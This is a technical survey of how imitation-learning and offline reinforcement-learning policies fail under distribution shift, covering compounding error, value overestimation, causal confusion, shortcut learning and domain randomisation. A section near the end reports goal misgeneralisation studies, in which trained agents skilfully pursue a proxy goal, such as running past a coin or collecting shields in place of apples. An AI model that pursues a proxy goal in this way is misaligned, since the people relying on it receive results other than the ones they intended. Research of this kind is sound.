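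The other method adds random noise to each of the expert's commands before the robot executes it, but records the command the expert intended. The data then show how the expert gets back on course. Zhang and colleagues mix these runs with undisturbed ones, because training only on disturbed runs leaves the normal path poorly covered. This works even if the robot is unstable when left alone, provided that the expert keeps it stable and that both the dynamics and the policies are smooth. The bound on the error in use then grows only linearly with T. In HalfCheetah, the method did about as well as DAgger without running the learner to collect data. Recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones was catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be unsuitable for very dexterous tasks.

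It is still unclear why chunking helps in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit to using older observations. Less error has built up by the start of a chunk than by its end, so the observation from the start looks more like the training data. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors and measured whether they grew. The errors did not consistently shrink, whether the robot finished the chunk or the policy replanned. The stability that Zhang and colleagues assume may therefore be missing from some tasks where chunking works. Goyal recommends training policies explicitly on disturbances, since ordinary cloning doesn't reliably teach them to recover.

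### When the environment changes as well

Errors can compound even in an unchanged environment, but a change makes this start sooner. Suppose a moved camera raises the error rate on the expert's path from 0.001 to 0.01 per step. The first mistake then comes after about 100 steps on average instead of 1,000. In the worst case above, the expected number of mistakes in a 100-step task rises from about 5 to about 37.

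A policy can leave the expert's path when the dynamics change, even if it copies every action correctly. Suppose a cart starts braking 0.6 m from the wall, as the expert did, but the floor is wet. At 0.4 m from the wall it is still moving at 1.8 m/s, a state that does not appear in the dry-floor recordings.

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, tried to broaden the training data first and correct the policy later. Their method, RAIL, adds a large collection of imperfect demonstrations to expert ones, including some from policies that act at random. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability d that a state and action came from the expert. Cloning then weights each example by d/(1 − d), so an example with d = 0.75 has a weight of 3 and one with d = 0.25 has a weight of 1/3.

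Yoon and Seo tested the policies on four simulated robots and added random noise to the state to push them away from familiar situations. The table gives average scores over 10 runs, where 100 is roughly expert level. Noise of 0.2 was the strongest setting. CCIL, a rival method, learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to generate corrective examples.

| Simulated robot | Cloning, no noise | RAIL, no noise | Cloning, noise 0.2 | CCIL, noise 0.2 | RAIL, noise 0.2 |
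|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95.0 | 94.5 | 10.5 | 53.7 | 62.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 92.4 | 93.3 | 6.0 | 42.4 | 49.6 |
| Walker2d | 109.3 | 108.8 | 1.3 | 22.7 | 48.6 |
| Ant | 92.9 | 92.6 | 5.6 | 21.8 | 38.7 |

The methods performed almost equally without noise, so the ordinary test did not show how much their performance would differ with it. RAIL still lost between a third and three-fifths of its score at the strongest noise setting. Part of its advantage probably comes from having more data. Extra data with broad coverage, including random behaviour, helped more than additional near-expert demonstrations.

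After deployment, RAIL checks how likely the current state is under the training data. If the state remains unfamiliar for more than 20 steps, RAIL uses the robot's recent experience as another set of imperfect demonstrations and updates both networks, without rewards or an expert. This improved scores more than the other online methods in the comparison did. Plain cloning of the robot's own experience made performance worse because it treats every action as correct, including the mistakes. Updating only when states looked unfamiliar worked better than updating constantly, and cut training time by about 54%.

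Unlike DAgger, the online stage has no source of correct actions for a new state. It can only give more weight to the robot's own actions that the discriminator scores as expert-like, and those scores may be poor far from the training data. Yoon and Seo chose the detection threshold and the 20-step delay by searching over possible values, and they ran all their tests in simulation, so it is not yet known whether the same settings would work on a physical robot.

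## Why value estimates mislead outside the training data

Cloning gives a robot no way to tell good actions from bad ones in states the expert never reached. A value function, Q(s, a), assigns a value to every action in every state, but its values for unrecorded actions are extrapolations, and the standard method of learning Q tends to select the most inflated ones.

### A maximum over unchecked values

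Q-learning goes through the recorded steps and moves each estimate a little towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is a small step size. The state s, action a, reward r and next state s′ all come from the data, but a′ might not, because the maximum is taken over every action available in s′, including those that were never taken there in the data. An agent that learns online will eventually try an overrated action, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an agent trained offline can't try the action during training, so it never gets that correction.

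Taking the maximum of several action-value estimates inflates the result even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose a state has ten actions, each truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate is then about 1.54 on average, although the state is worth 0.

Repeated updates pass this error to earlier states. Suppose the state before this one also has ten actions, all of which lead here without reward, and γ = 0.9. The target for each is 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4. If the new estimates have errors of the same size as before, the highest will be about 2.9. One state earlier the figure is 4.2, and over a long chain it approaches 1.54 / (1 − 0.9), or about 15, even though the true values are all 0.

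More data improves the estimates only for the actions it contains. If each estimate were the average of 100 such noisy results, the errors would shrink tenfold and the overestimate would fall to about 0.15. But suppose the data shows that one action is worth exactly 0 and contains nothing about the other nine. The chance that all nine other estimates fall below 0 is 1 in 512, so a policy that picks the highest estimate will almost always choose an action that is not in the data.

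The errors can also be systematic. Suppose, for simplicity, that the cart's computer chooses its braking point in advance, so the action is a distance from the wall. On the dry floor, braking at 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 m earns rewards of 0.31, 0.51, 0.71 and 0.91. If no recorded driver braked closer than 0.6 m, a network that continues the straight line will predict a reward of 1.11 for braking at 0.4 m. That is above the highest possible reward, and the cart would hit the wall and earn 0.

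### Three forms of pessimism

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) restricts the maximum to actions that the data support. It first trains a cloned policy, π_β, to estimate how often the recorded behaviour included each action. Where the choice is among a fixed list of actions, the target becomes

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over those a′ with π_β(a′ | s′) > k · max π_β(· | s′)

With k = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. As k approaches 1, only the most common action remains and the method becomes behavioural cloning. For continuous actions, BCQ draws several candidate actions from a model of the recorded behaviour and chooses among them.

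BCQ can discard good actions that are rare. Suppose 90% of drivers braked at 1.2 m and 10% at 0.6 m. With k = 0.5, an action must be more than half as common as the most popular one, so BCQ rules out braking at 0.6 m, even though it earns three times as much in the records. Setting k to 0.1 would allow it, along with other rare actions whose estimates rest on very few results.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) keeps the full maximum but adds a penalty to the training loss:

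½ E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²] + α E[log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

The sum runs over all actions b, recorded or not, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum behaves like a smoothed maximum, so minimising it mostly lowers the highest estimates. The last term raises the estimates of recorded actions. The false estimate of 1.11 for braking at 0.4 m therefore falls, because the data contain no examples of braking at that distance for the last term to raise.

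The penalty also lowers the estimate of an unrecorded action that happens to be excellent, and it distorts the estimates of recorded actions. If the model stores a separate number for every state and action, the loss is smallest when a recorded action's estimate lies α(q/p − 1) below its target, where p is the action's share of the data in that state and q is its share of the sum of exponentials. An action with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 ends up 4α too low, so CQL, too, undervalues actions that are good but rare.

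*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It learns Q together with a state value V, and Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, write its two losses as

E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

E[|τ − 1(x < 0)| x²], with x = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where 1(x < 0) equals 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. A larger τ makes it costlier for V to be too low than too high, which moves V towards the best recorded action. If half the drivers brake at 1.2 m and half at 0.6 m, the average is 0.61, and τ = 0.8 gives 0.79.

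That is still below the 0.91 that the better drivers earn. If only 10% of drivers brake at 0.6 m, V drops to 0.49. A higher τ would bring V closer to 0.91 but make it depend on few records. IQL also needs a step to turn its values into a policy, usually cloning with each recorded action weighted by exp(β(Q − V)), where β is a chosen constant. The policy then favours the better recorded actions but has little scope to improve on them.

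### Unseen game levels and shopping requests

All three methods were designed for a policy that will run in the environment its data came from. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested them on unseen levels of the 16 Procgen games. For each game, they trained an agent online on 200 levels, recorded a million steps of its play, and trained new policies on the recordings. They used 50 other levels to choose settings (k = 0.5 for BCQ and τ = 0.8 for IQL) and scored the policies on levels outside both sets.

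Plain cloning had the highest average score on the unseen levels. It beat BCQ, CQL and IQL in 12 of the 16 games, though the margin was tiny in some. The table gives average returns for five games, first on the training levels and then on unseen ones.

| Game | Cloning | BCQ | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 8.27 → 4.91 | 2.19 → 0.87 | 1.89 → 0.98 | 5.22 → 2.33 |
| Maze | 9.00 → 4.46 | 7.78 → 2.48 | 7.34 → 3.04 | 7.48 → 2.68 |
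| Miner | 12.36 → 7.85 | 8.30 → 1.46 | 6.98 → 2.21 | 8.48 → 1.66 |
| Bossfight | 7.16 → 5.87 | 7.40 → 6.53 | 8.57 → 8.13 | 8.45 → 7.62 |
| Starpilot | 20.91 → 17.69 | 25.94 → 22.21 | 26.36 → 22.42 | 24.11 → 22.88 |

Recordings of an expert favour cloning, so Mediratta and colleagues repeated the test with half the data taken from an earlier version of the agent that scored half as well. Cloning again beat all three offline reinforcement learning methods in 12 games, even though those methods should have an advantage on mixed data because they use the rewards. The four exceptions were again Bigfish, Bossfight, Fruitbot and Starpilot.

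Mediratta and colleagues suggest that pessimism explains the result. They argue that in an unfamiliar level, a policy that avoids untried actions falls back on poor ones, whereas a cloned policy does whatever the expert did in the most similar training state. They did not test this explanation, and it can't account for the whole result. With expert data, cloning also beat the other three methods on the training levels in 12 games. In Climber, CQL scored 1.89 on levels it had trained on, against 8.27 for cloning, so most of its shortfall did not come from new levels. The explanation fits Miner better, because IQL's score fell by 80% from training to unseen levels and cloning's fell by 36%. With the mixed data, the average gap between training and unseen levels was similar for all methods.

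These algorithms may have trouble learning many levels at once. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games, which also makes a programming error an unlikely cause. The design of their network, which had about a million parameters, may matter too. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2023) reports that, with wider networks, normalised features and a different loss for the values, offline Q-learning on many Atari games kept improving as the model grew.

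The second test used WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million products, in which an agent reads a request and must find, customise and buy a matching item. The test changes the request but not the shop. After training on 398 human demonstrations, cloning earned a higher average score than BCQ or CQL on 500 unseen requests and fully satisfied more of them. BCQ had been slightly ahead in full successes on the training requests. With longer training, every method scored higher on familiar requests but lower on new ones. None of the tests held back a whole product category, so the new requests may have been fairly similar to the old ones.

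More varied data did help on new Procgen levels. Mediratta and colleagues kept the total at a million steps but drew them from more levels, up to 100,000. Scores on unseen levels rose for every method, while scores on training levels hardly changed. Ten times as much data from the same 200 levels made little difference.

Other additions have improved on the standard offline methods. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (2021) trained the network to give similar representations to situations with similar futures, and outperformed CQL on an earlier offline version of Procgen. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) learned a simulator from the recordings and trained a policy on the most informative simulated scenarios. It beat offline reinforcement learning on unseen levels of seven Procgen games.

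### Unfamiliar states in a familiar environment

A policy can reach states that its training data do not cover, even in a familiar level. Park and colleagues studied how much this matters when the algorithm guards against overestimating the value of actions. They trained value functions, then derived policies from them in a separate step, and varied the amount of data used for each. The study included 15,488 runs across eight simulated environments.

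How the policy was derived from the values often mattered more than how the values were learned. On a simulated walking robot with exploratory data, weighted cloning scored 99. A policy trained to increase Q directly, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, scored 191 using the same value function. This second method matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 comparisons. Some poor results that look like a failure of value learning therefore come from how the policy uses the values.

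Park and colleagues then took policies trained offline with IQL and continued training them online in six tasks. They measured how far each policy's actions were from a strong expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out recordings, and the states the policy itself reached. In many of the tasks, online training reduced the error in the states the policy reached, while the error in the recorded states stayed flat. Offline training had apparently already reduced that error about as far as it could. The error in the states the policy reached was also the best predictor of its return.

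A learned policy can drift away from the expert's path into unfamiliar states, which is also what causes compounding error in cloning. Pessimism discourages unfamiliar actions in recorded states, but broader data are needed to teach the policy what to do in unfamiliar ones. When Park and colleagues added noise to the expert that collected the data, the recordings contained more mistakes but also more kinds of state, and the resulting policies were generally better.

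They also found useful information in the value function that the policy had not absorbed. Their method OPEX leaves both networks unchanged and adjusts each action as the robot runs:

a ← a + c ∂Q(s, a)/∂a

where c is a small constant. This moves the action slightly in the direction that raises its estimated value, and it improved returns in many of the tasks. So value estimates can still be a good guide in unfamiliar states, at least for small changes to a sensible action. The danger lies in searching freely for the highest one.

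All of these experiments took place in the environment that produced the data. Distance from an expert's actions is also an imperfect measure, because it counts a different but equally good action as an error, though Park and colleagues found that it tracked performance closely.

### Where the penalty falls

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that when a policy will be used somewhere new, the amount of pessimism in offline training matters less than its structure. They call a value function pessimistic if it never exceeds the true value in the recorded states, and they measure the amount of pessimism by the largest shortfall.

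The test task is a simulated arm with two joints. Its shoulder sits on a circle, and its hand has to reach the centre. Training used four shoulder positions 90° apart, and testing used 100 other angles. The best joint torques are the same at every angle, so a good policy should ignore the rotation.

To isolate the effect of pessimism, Weltevrede and colleagues trained a network to copy preset values instead of using offline learning. They started from good estimates and lowered the values of the inferior actions. One set of values had the same penalties at all four positions, while the other had penalties that varied by position for two of the actions. The table shows the average return at new angles over 50 training runs. The best possible return is about 1.

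| Largest penalty | Same at every position | Different between positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

A consistent penalty ten times the maximum return did no harm, while an inconsistent penalty of 0.1 was already worse than a consistent one of the same size. The two columns match at 0.01 because the value sets there are identical. Weltevrede and colleagues also prove, for infinitely wide networks, that any amount of consistent pessimism can leave the policy optimal in new environments with high probability, provided the gap between the best action and the rest stays large enough. For some tasks, they prove that a mild but inconsistent penalty is certain to do worse than a huge consistent one.

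In real offline training, the penalties depend on what the recorded drivers or robots did. Imagine two dry aisles that are identical except that one faces north and the other east. The cautious drivers in the north aisle always braked at 1.2 m, while those in the east aisle also tried 0.6 m. CQL then lowers the value of braking at 0.6 m in the north aisle only. A network trained on both aisles may learn that direction matters and apply this false rule in a third aisle.

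The experiment favours pessimism more than practice would, though, because Weltevrede and colleagues knew which actions were inferior and lowered only the values of those actions. A bigger consistent penalty therefore increased the best action's lead, which probably explains why the scores in the middle column rise. An offline algorithm doesn't know which actions are inferior, and may lower the best action's value if that action is missing from the data.

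A designer who knows the symmetry can enforce it during training. Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on expert data from one shoulder position, and it scored 0.49 at new angles. Adding rotated copies of the data raised the score to 0.94. A consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different outputs for an observation and its rotated copy, raised it to 0.98. With poor data, the three scores were 0.32, 0.61 and 0.85. For CQL with poor data, rotated copies and the consistency loss both scored 0.60. These results come from one simulated task with a symmetry known in advance.

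### A well-supported action on the wrong floor

A change in friction changes which action is best, so friction is not a symmetry of this sort. Suppose the cart's records all come from the dry floor and include many runs that braked at 0.6 m and none that braked later. The false estimate of 1.11 could then send the cart into the wall, but with pessimism the cart brakes at 0.6 m and earns 0.91. Pessimism is good at guarding against unsupported actions in the environment that produced the data.

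On the wet floor, braking at 0.6 m ends in a crash, but its estimated value is still about 0.91. Because the action is common in the data, BCQ permits it and CQL lowers its value little, if at all. IQL learned the value directly from recorded results. All three methods rely on the dry-floor records to determine which actions the data supports, and those records stay the same when the floor is wet. An estimate that is cautious for one environment can therefore be far too optimistic for another. The cart now needs to brake at 1.2 m, which the records correctly show to be a poor choice on a dry floor.

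Ni and colleagues make the same distinction between incomplete data and an environment that has changed since the recording. They also describe a drawback of pessimism for any policy that keeps learning after deployment, whether or not the environment has changed. If offline training has driven an action's probability almost to zero, the action may be hard to recover, even when new experience would show it to be good. On the wet floor, a cart that has learned almost never to brake at 1.2 m could hit the wall many times before trying it. Ni and colleagues prefer to keep such actions available, for instance with Bayesian methods, which retain several possible environments until experience rules some out.

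## When training data do not show which features matter

A wet floor changes which action is best, but a policy can also fail when the best action is the same as in training. This can happen when the recordings fit more than one rule for choosing that action. Suppose every training wall has a painted line on the floor 0.6 m in front of it. Then "brake at 0.6 m" and "brake at the line" fit all the recordings equally well, including held-out recordings from the same rooms. The table shows what each rule earns on a dry floor after someone repaints the line.

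| Distance from line to wall | Brake at 0.6 m | Brake at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1.2 m | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 m | 0.91 | 0 (hits the wall at 0.9 m/s) |
| No line | 0.91 | 0 (never brakes) |

When two rules fit the training data equally well, which one the network learns depends on its *inductive biases* (its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others) and on chance, such as the random starting weights (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). More recordings from the same rooms would not change this.

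### Mistaking an effect for a cause

The misleading cue can also be a consequence of the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so "brake if the light is on" accurately predicts the driver's actions. The rule is useless on the road, because the light stays off until the network brakes for some other reason. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives better. In *causal confusion*, the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it, so extra information can make the policy worse.

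When the cart starts 3 m from the wall, the expert lets it roll for 12 decisions and then brakes for about 5. A policy that always repeats the previous action agrees with the expert on about 94% of these decisions. It is wrong only when the braking starts, but when it controls the cart itself, it never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One set of policies also received the previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the image. The other set received random noise in place of the number, or the image without the symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings better than the other policies did, but earned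 lower rewards when they played.

De Haan and colleagues quote driving results from Wang and others that follow the same pattern. Giving a policy the car's recent path improved its predictions on held-out data, but raised the average number of interventions from 1.3 to 2.9 and collisions from 3.4 to 6.5, with wide variation around both averages. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and says it is widespread among policies that receive past observations. The problem complicates the case for giving policies memory, because the record of the past that a cart needs to detect a wet floor can also reveal its previous action.

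### Testing the candidate causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train policies that use different sets of features and then find out which set works. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets. A single network can represent them all if it receives

[X ⊙ G, G]

where X is the list of features, G is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two item by item, so that a zero hides a feature. Training draws G at random for each example. The search for the best G can then use the rewards from trial runs:

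1. Choose a set of features and run the corresponding policy for a whole episode.
2. Record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the reward from which features were in use.
4. Choose the next set at random, favouring those with high predicted rewards, and repeat.

If the cart's features are its distance from the wall and a brake light, there are only four possible sets of features. Distance alone scores 0.91 and the light alone scores 0, so a few runs are enough to identify the right set. In the two control tasks, the search found the true causes within tens of episodes. It also removed the harm from the extra cue in Pong and UpNDown, and reduced it in Enduro.

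Alternatively, the method can ask the expert about states collected from trial runs. It picks the states where the candidate policies disagree most and keeps the set of features that best matches the expert's answers. This took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds in one control task and tens of thousands in the other to reach similar rewards. But the queries didn't help in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

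Both versions need features that separate causes from cues. If a single feature mixes the two, no choice of G can hide the cue and keep the cause. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one control task in this way, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They also failed to identify the causes from the recordings alone. Once the previous state and action were known, even the true causes added almost no information about the expert's next action, because the past already determined them.

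Trial runs reveal that the policy relies on the brake light because the link between the light and braking no longer holds when the policy itself drives. Trial runs in the training rooms would not reveal reliance on the painted line, because the line there is always 0.6 m from the wall, however the cart behaves. To reveal it, someone has to move the line or show the expert a picture in which it has moved.

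Later methods need less interaction. The 2020 copycat method can work from recordings alone, partly because it assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead use control over the starting state to decide which features to hide, with no expert queries or rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a true cause. Their tests covered only two simple simulated systems, so they provide little evidence about policies that work from camera images.

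### Robot data from separate collections

Large robot datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks, so a policy can infer the task from the surroundings. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of smaller datasets with over a million robot episodes. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks appear in more than one of those datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, three policies trained on the collection all went to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon and can tasks came from different datasets.

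*Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that is irrelevant to the task but happened to go with the right action in training. Xing and colleagues measure the opportunity for it with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if task and viewpoint are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and no link between task and viewpoint inside either one, it equals

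4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C = 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C = 8 and the result is 1/3. The viewpoint still shows which sub-dataset a recording came from, however, and so rules out half the tasks. Variety within each sub-dataset makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it.

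Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove the correlation between viewpoint and task, but the proportions have to be similar too. Xing and colleagues give a second formula, an upper bound that falls to 0 when the two sub-datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints, which is too optimistic. Suppose one sub-dataset uses camera A in 99% of its recordings and task A in 99%, and the other does the same with camera B and task B. Both contain both cameras and both tasks, but the camera still predicts the task 98% of the time.

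In simulation, Xing and colleagues linked each set of object positions to its own range of camera angles, then swapped the pairings for the test. All three models went from no successes to some when the ranges were widened or brought closer together. But increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, with a different one for each task, reduced one model's success on swapped pairings to zero.

They then fine-tuned π₀ on a real arm. In training, the left camera was always paired with an instruction to move a tissue bag and the right camera with an instruction to move a snack bag, although both bags were on the table. For the test, they swapped the cameras. People watched the videos and gave each run a shortcut score of 1 if the arm clearly did the task paired with that camera in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 otherwise.

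| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The demonstrations with the third object never showed either bag from the wrong side, but they did show the network the same task from both cameras. Some of the improvement could come from the extra demonstrations, but that can't explain the gain from artificial images, which added no new robot movements. With about 10 trials per condition, the difference between 75% and 55% could easily be chance.

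In another real-arm test, digitally swapping objects between scenes lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. All of these tests used small, deliberately confounded datasets. Xing and colleagues did not try the remedies on all of Open X-Embodiment or identify which shortcuts its policies use. When the scene already identifies the task, the instruction adds no information, which may help explain why some models in LIBERO-Plus ignored their instructions.

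### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new environment and use them for the wrong purpose. This is *goal misgeneralisation*. Write R for the intended reward, R′ for some other reward (the *proxy*), and π_R and π_R′ for policies that maximise each. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define it by two conditions:

in training, π ≈ π_R ≈ π_R′

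in the new environments, π ≈ π_R′ but not π_R

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random reachable places. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

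Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude rule that only moved or jumped right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one recorded level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

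Koch and colleagues trained separate agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels. Agents ran past the coin to the end of the level less often as that percentage rose.

The value function had also learned the wrong thing. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not clearly change them. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the highest estimated value was just in front of the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to rate the wall highly, so checking one would not have revealed what the other had learned.

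In CoinRun, the proxy fits the training levels perfectly, but agents can also learn a proxy that fits imperfectly. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields gave protection but no reward. In 25-step episodes, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters early on, but those trained on short episodes went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Their training had rewarded apples and never shields, so it contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, but using that information would have made little difference to the score. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

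Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is still capable of the intended task. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When it was paired with a guide that visited them in the wrong order, it followed the guide competently and collected penalties, even though it could observe the penalties. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a loss of capability.

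When several features identify the goal equally well in training, it is hard to predict which one an agent will follow. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always chose the star, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, tested each on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape usually mattered more. The two studies used different objects and networks, so neither result is a general rule.

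Training order also mattered. Brown and Young trained 96 of the agents on one goal and then another. Features of the first goal often still attracted an agent after the second stage, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. The latest training data may therefore not fully explain what a fine-tuned policy does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's traits more common.

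### Data in which cue and cause come apart

To find out which rule a policy follows, the tester needs situations in which the candidate rules call for different actions. Suppose the cart crashes in a new room where the floor is wet and the line is 0.4 m from the wall. A cart that follows the line would crash here, but so would one that brakes at 0.6 m, because the floor is wet. The crash therefore doesn't show which rule the cart was using. A run on a dry floor with the line still at 0.4 m would show this, because only a cart that follows the line would crash. Success can also mislead. On a wet floor with the line at 1.2 m, the cart that follows the line stops in time and earns 0.82, while the one that brakes at 0.6 m hits the wall.

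Scoring the policy on the suspected proxy also helps. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this in levels where the proxy and true goal led to different behaviour. Policies that did badly on the true goal still had enough skill to achieve the proxy, so incompetence was not the main reason for their low scores.

Tests of this kind only diagnose the problem. Correcting it requires training data that include such cases often enough to affect the result. If the line is at 1.2 m in 2% of the cart's dry-floor training runs and at 0.6 m in the rest, following the line lowers the average return by only 0.012. At 25%, the loss is 0.15, which favours learning the right rule much more strongly. Recordings in which line and distance always agree can't show which one matters, however many there are, and some ambiguity of this kind provably can't be removed offline.

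Someone who suspects that the policy relies on the line can repaint it at random distances or edit the images. Unsuspected cues are harder to deal with. Collecting data in many rooms would break some unnoticed accidental pairings, but only if the tasks don't change along with the rooms.

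## Training on many different environments

The more varied the training environments are, the more likely a new environment is to resemble one of them. Designers can get this variety from a simulator, where they can change anything they have modelled, or from recordings made in many real places.

### Randomising a simulator

*Domain randomisation* is training in simulators whose physics and appearance vary at random. Its objective is the average return over the sampled contexts:

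J(π) = E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from p(c)

Here R(π, c) is the expected return in context c, and the designers choose the distribution p. The basic algorithm is short:

1. Give each setting a range, for example friction from 0.2 to 0.6, and do the same for mass, sensor delay, lighting and camera position.
2. Draw a value for every setting and build the simulated scene.
3. Run the policy for an episode and record what happens.
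4. After many episodes in different scenes, change the weights in the direction that raises the average return.
5. Draw new settings and repeat.

Engineers don't have to measure the real floor's friction, as long as the range used in training includes it. They still routinely use this method for balance and walking. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robot company Figure, describes a whole-body controller for its humanoid that learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion data and more than 200,000 randomised simulations running in parallel.

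The ranges are hard to set by hand, because a narrow range may leave out real-world conditions, while a wide one may be too hard for an untrained policy to learn from. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated the choice. Training began in a single simulated environment. From time to time, the algorithm held one setting at the edge of its current range, drew the others at random and measured the policy's performance. It widened the range at that edge if average performance there was above an upper threshold, and narrowed it if the average was below a lower one. The environments therefore became harder only as the policy improved.

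The resulting network moved the fingers of a physical robot hand, while a conventional program calculated which faces of the cube to turn. In only ten trials, the hand solved the cube 60% of the time when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and 20% of the time when it took 26, the hardest case. A policy with manually set ranges never got halfway, although the best policy had also trained for much longer.

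The cart illustrates a limit of automatic widening. Suppose an edge of the range moves back whenever the average return there is below 0.5. A cart that can't measure friction can never keep a range from 0.2 to 0.4. If it brakes at 1.2 m, it earns only 0.31 at the dry end, and if it brakes later than about 1 m, it crashes at the wet end. OpenAI's network had a memory, so it could adjust to the particular hand and cube during a run.

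### How many environments are enough

The clearest early measurement of how the number of training environments affects generalisation comes from the Procgen games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on the full range of levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much worse on new levels than on their training levels. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels in some games. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough, even though agents had less practice on each level.

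Nobody could record a robot in 10,000 kitchens for every chore, but a study of real robot arms suggests that far fewer environments are needed. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 human demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 tests on physical robots. They varied the objects within one environment, the environments with one object, and both together. In all three experiments, performance on new objects, environments or combinations roughly followed a power law in the number used for training. Under a power law, each doubling of that number cuts the remaining shortfall by the same fraction, so each further improvement takes more new environments than the last.

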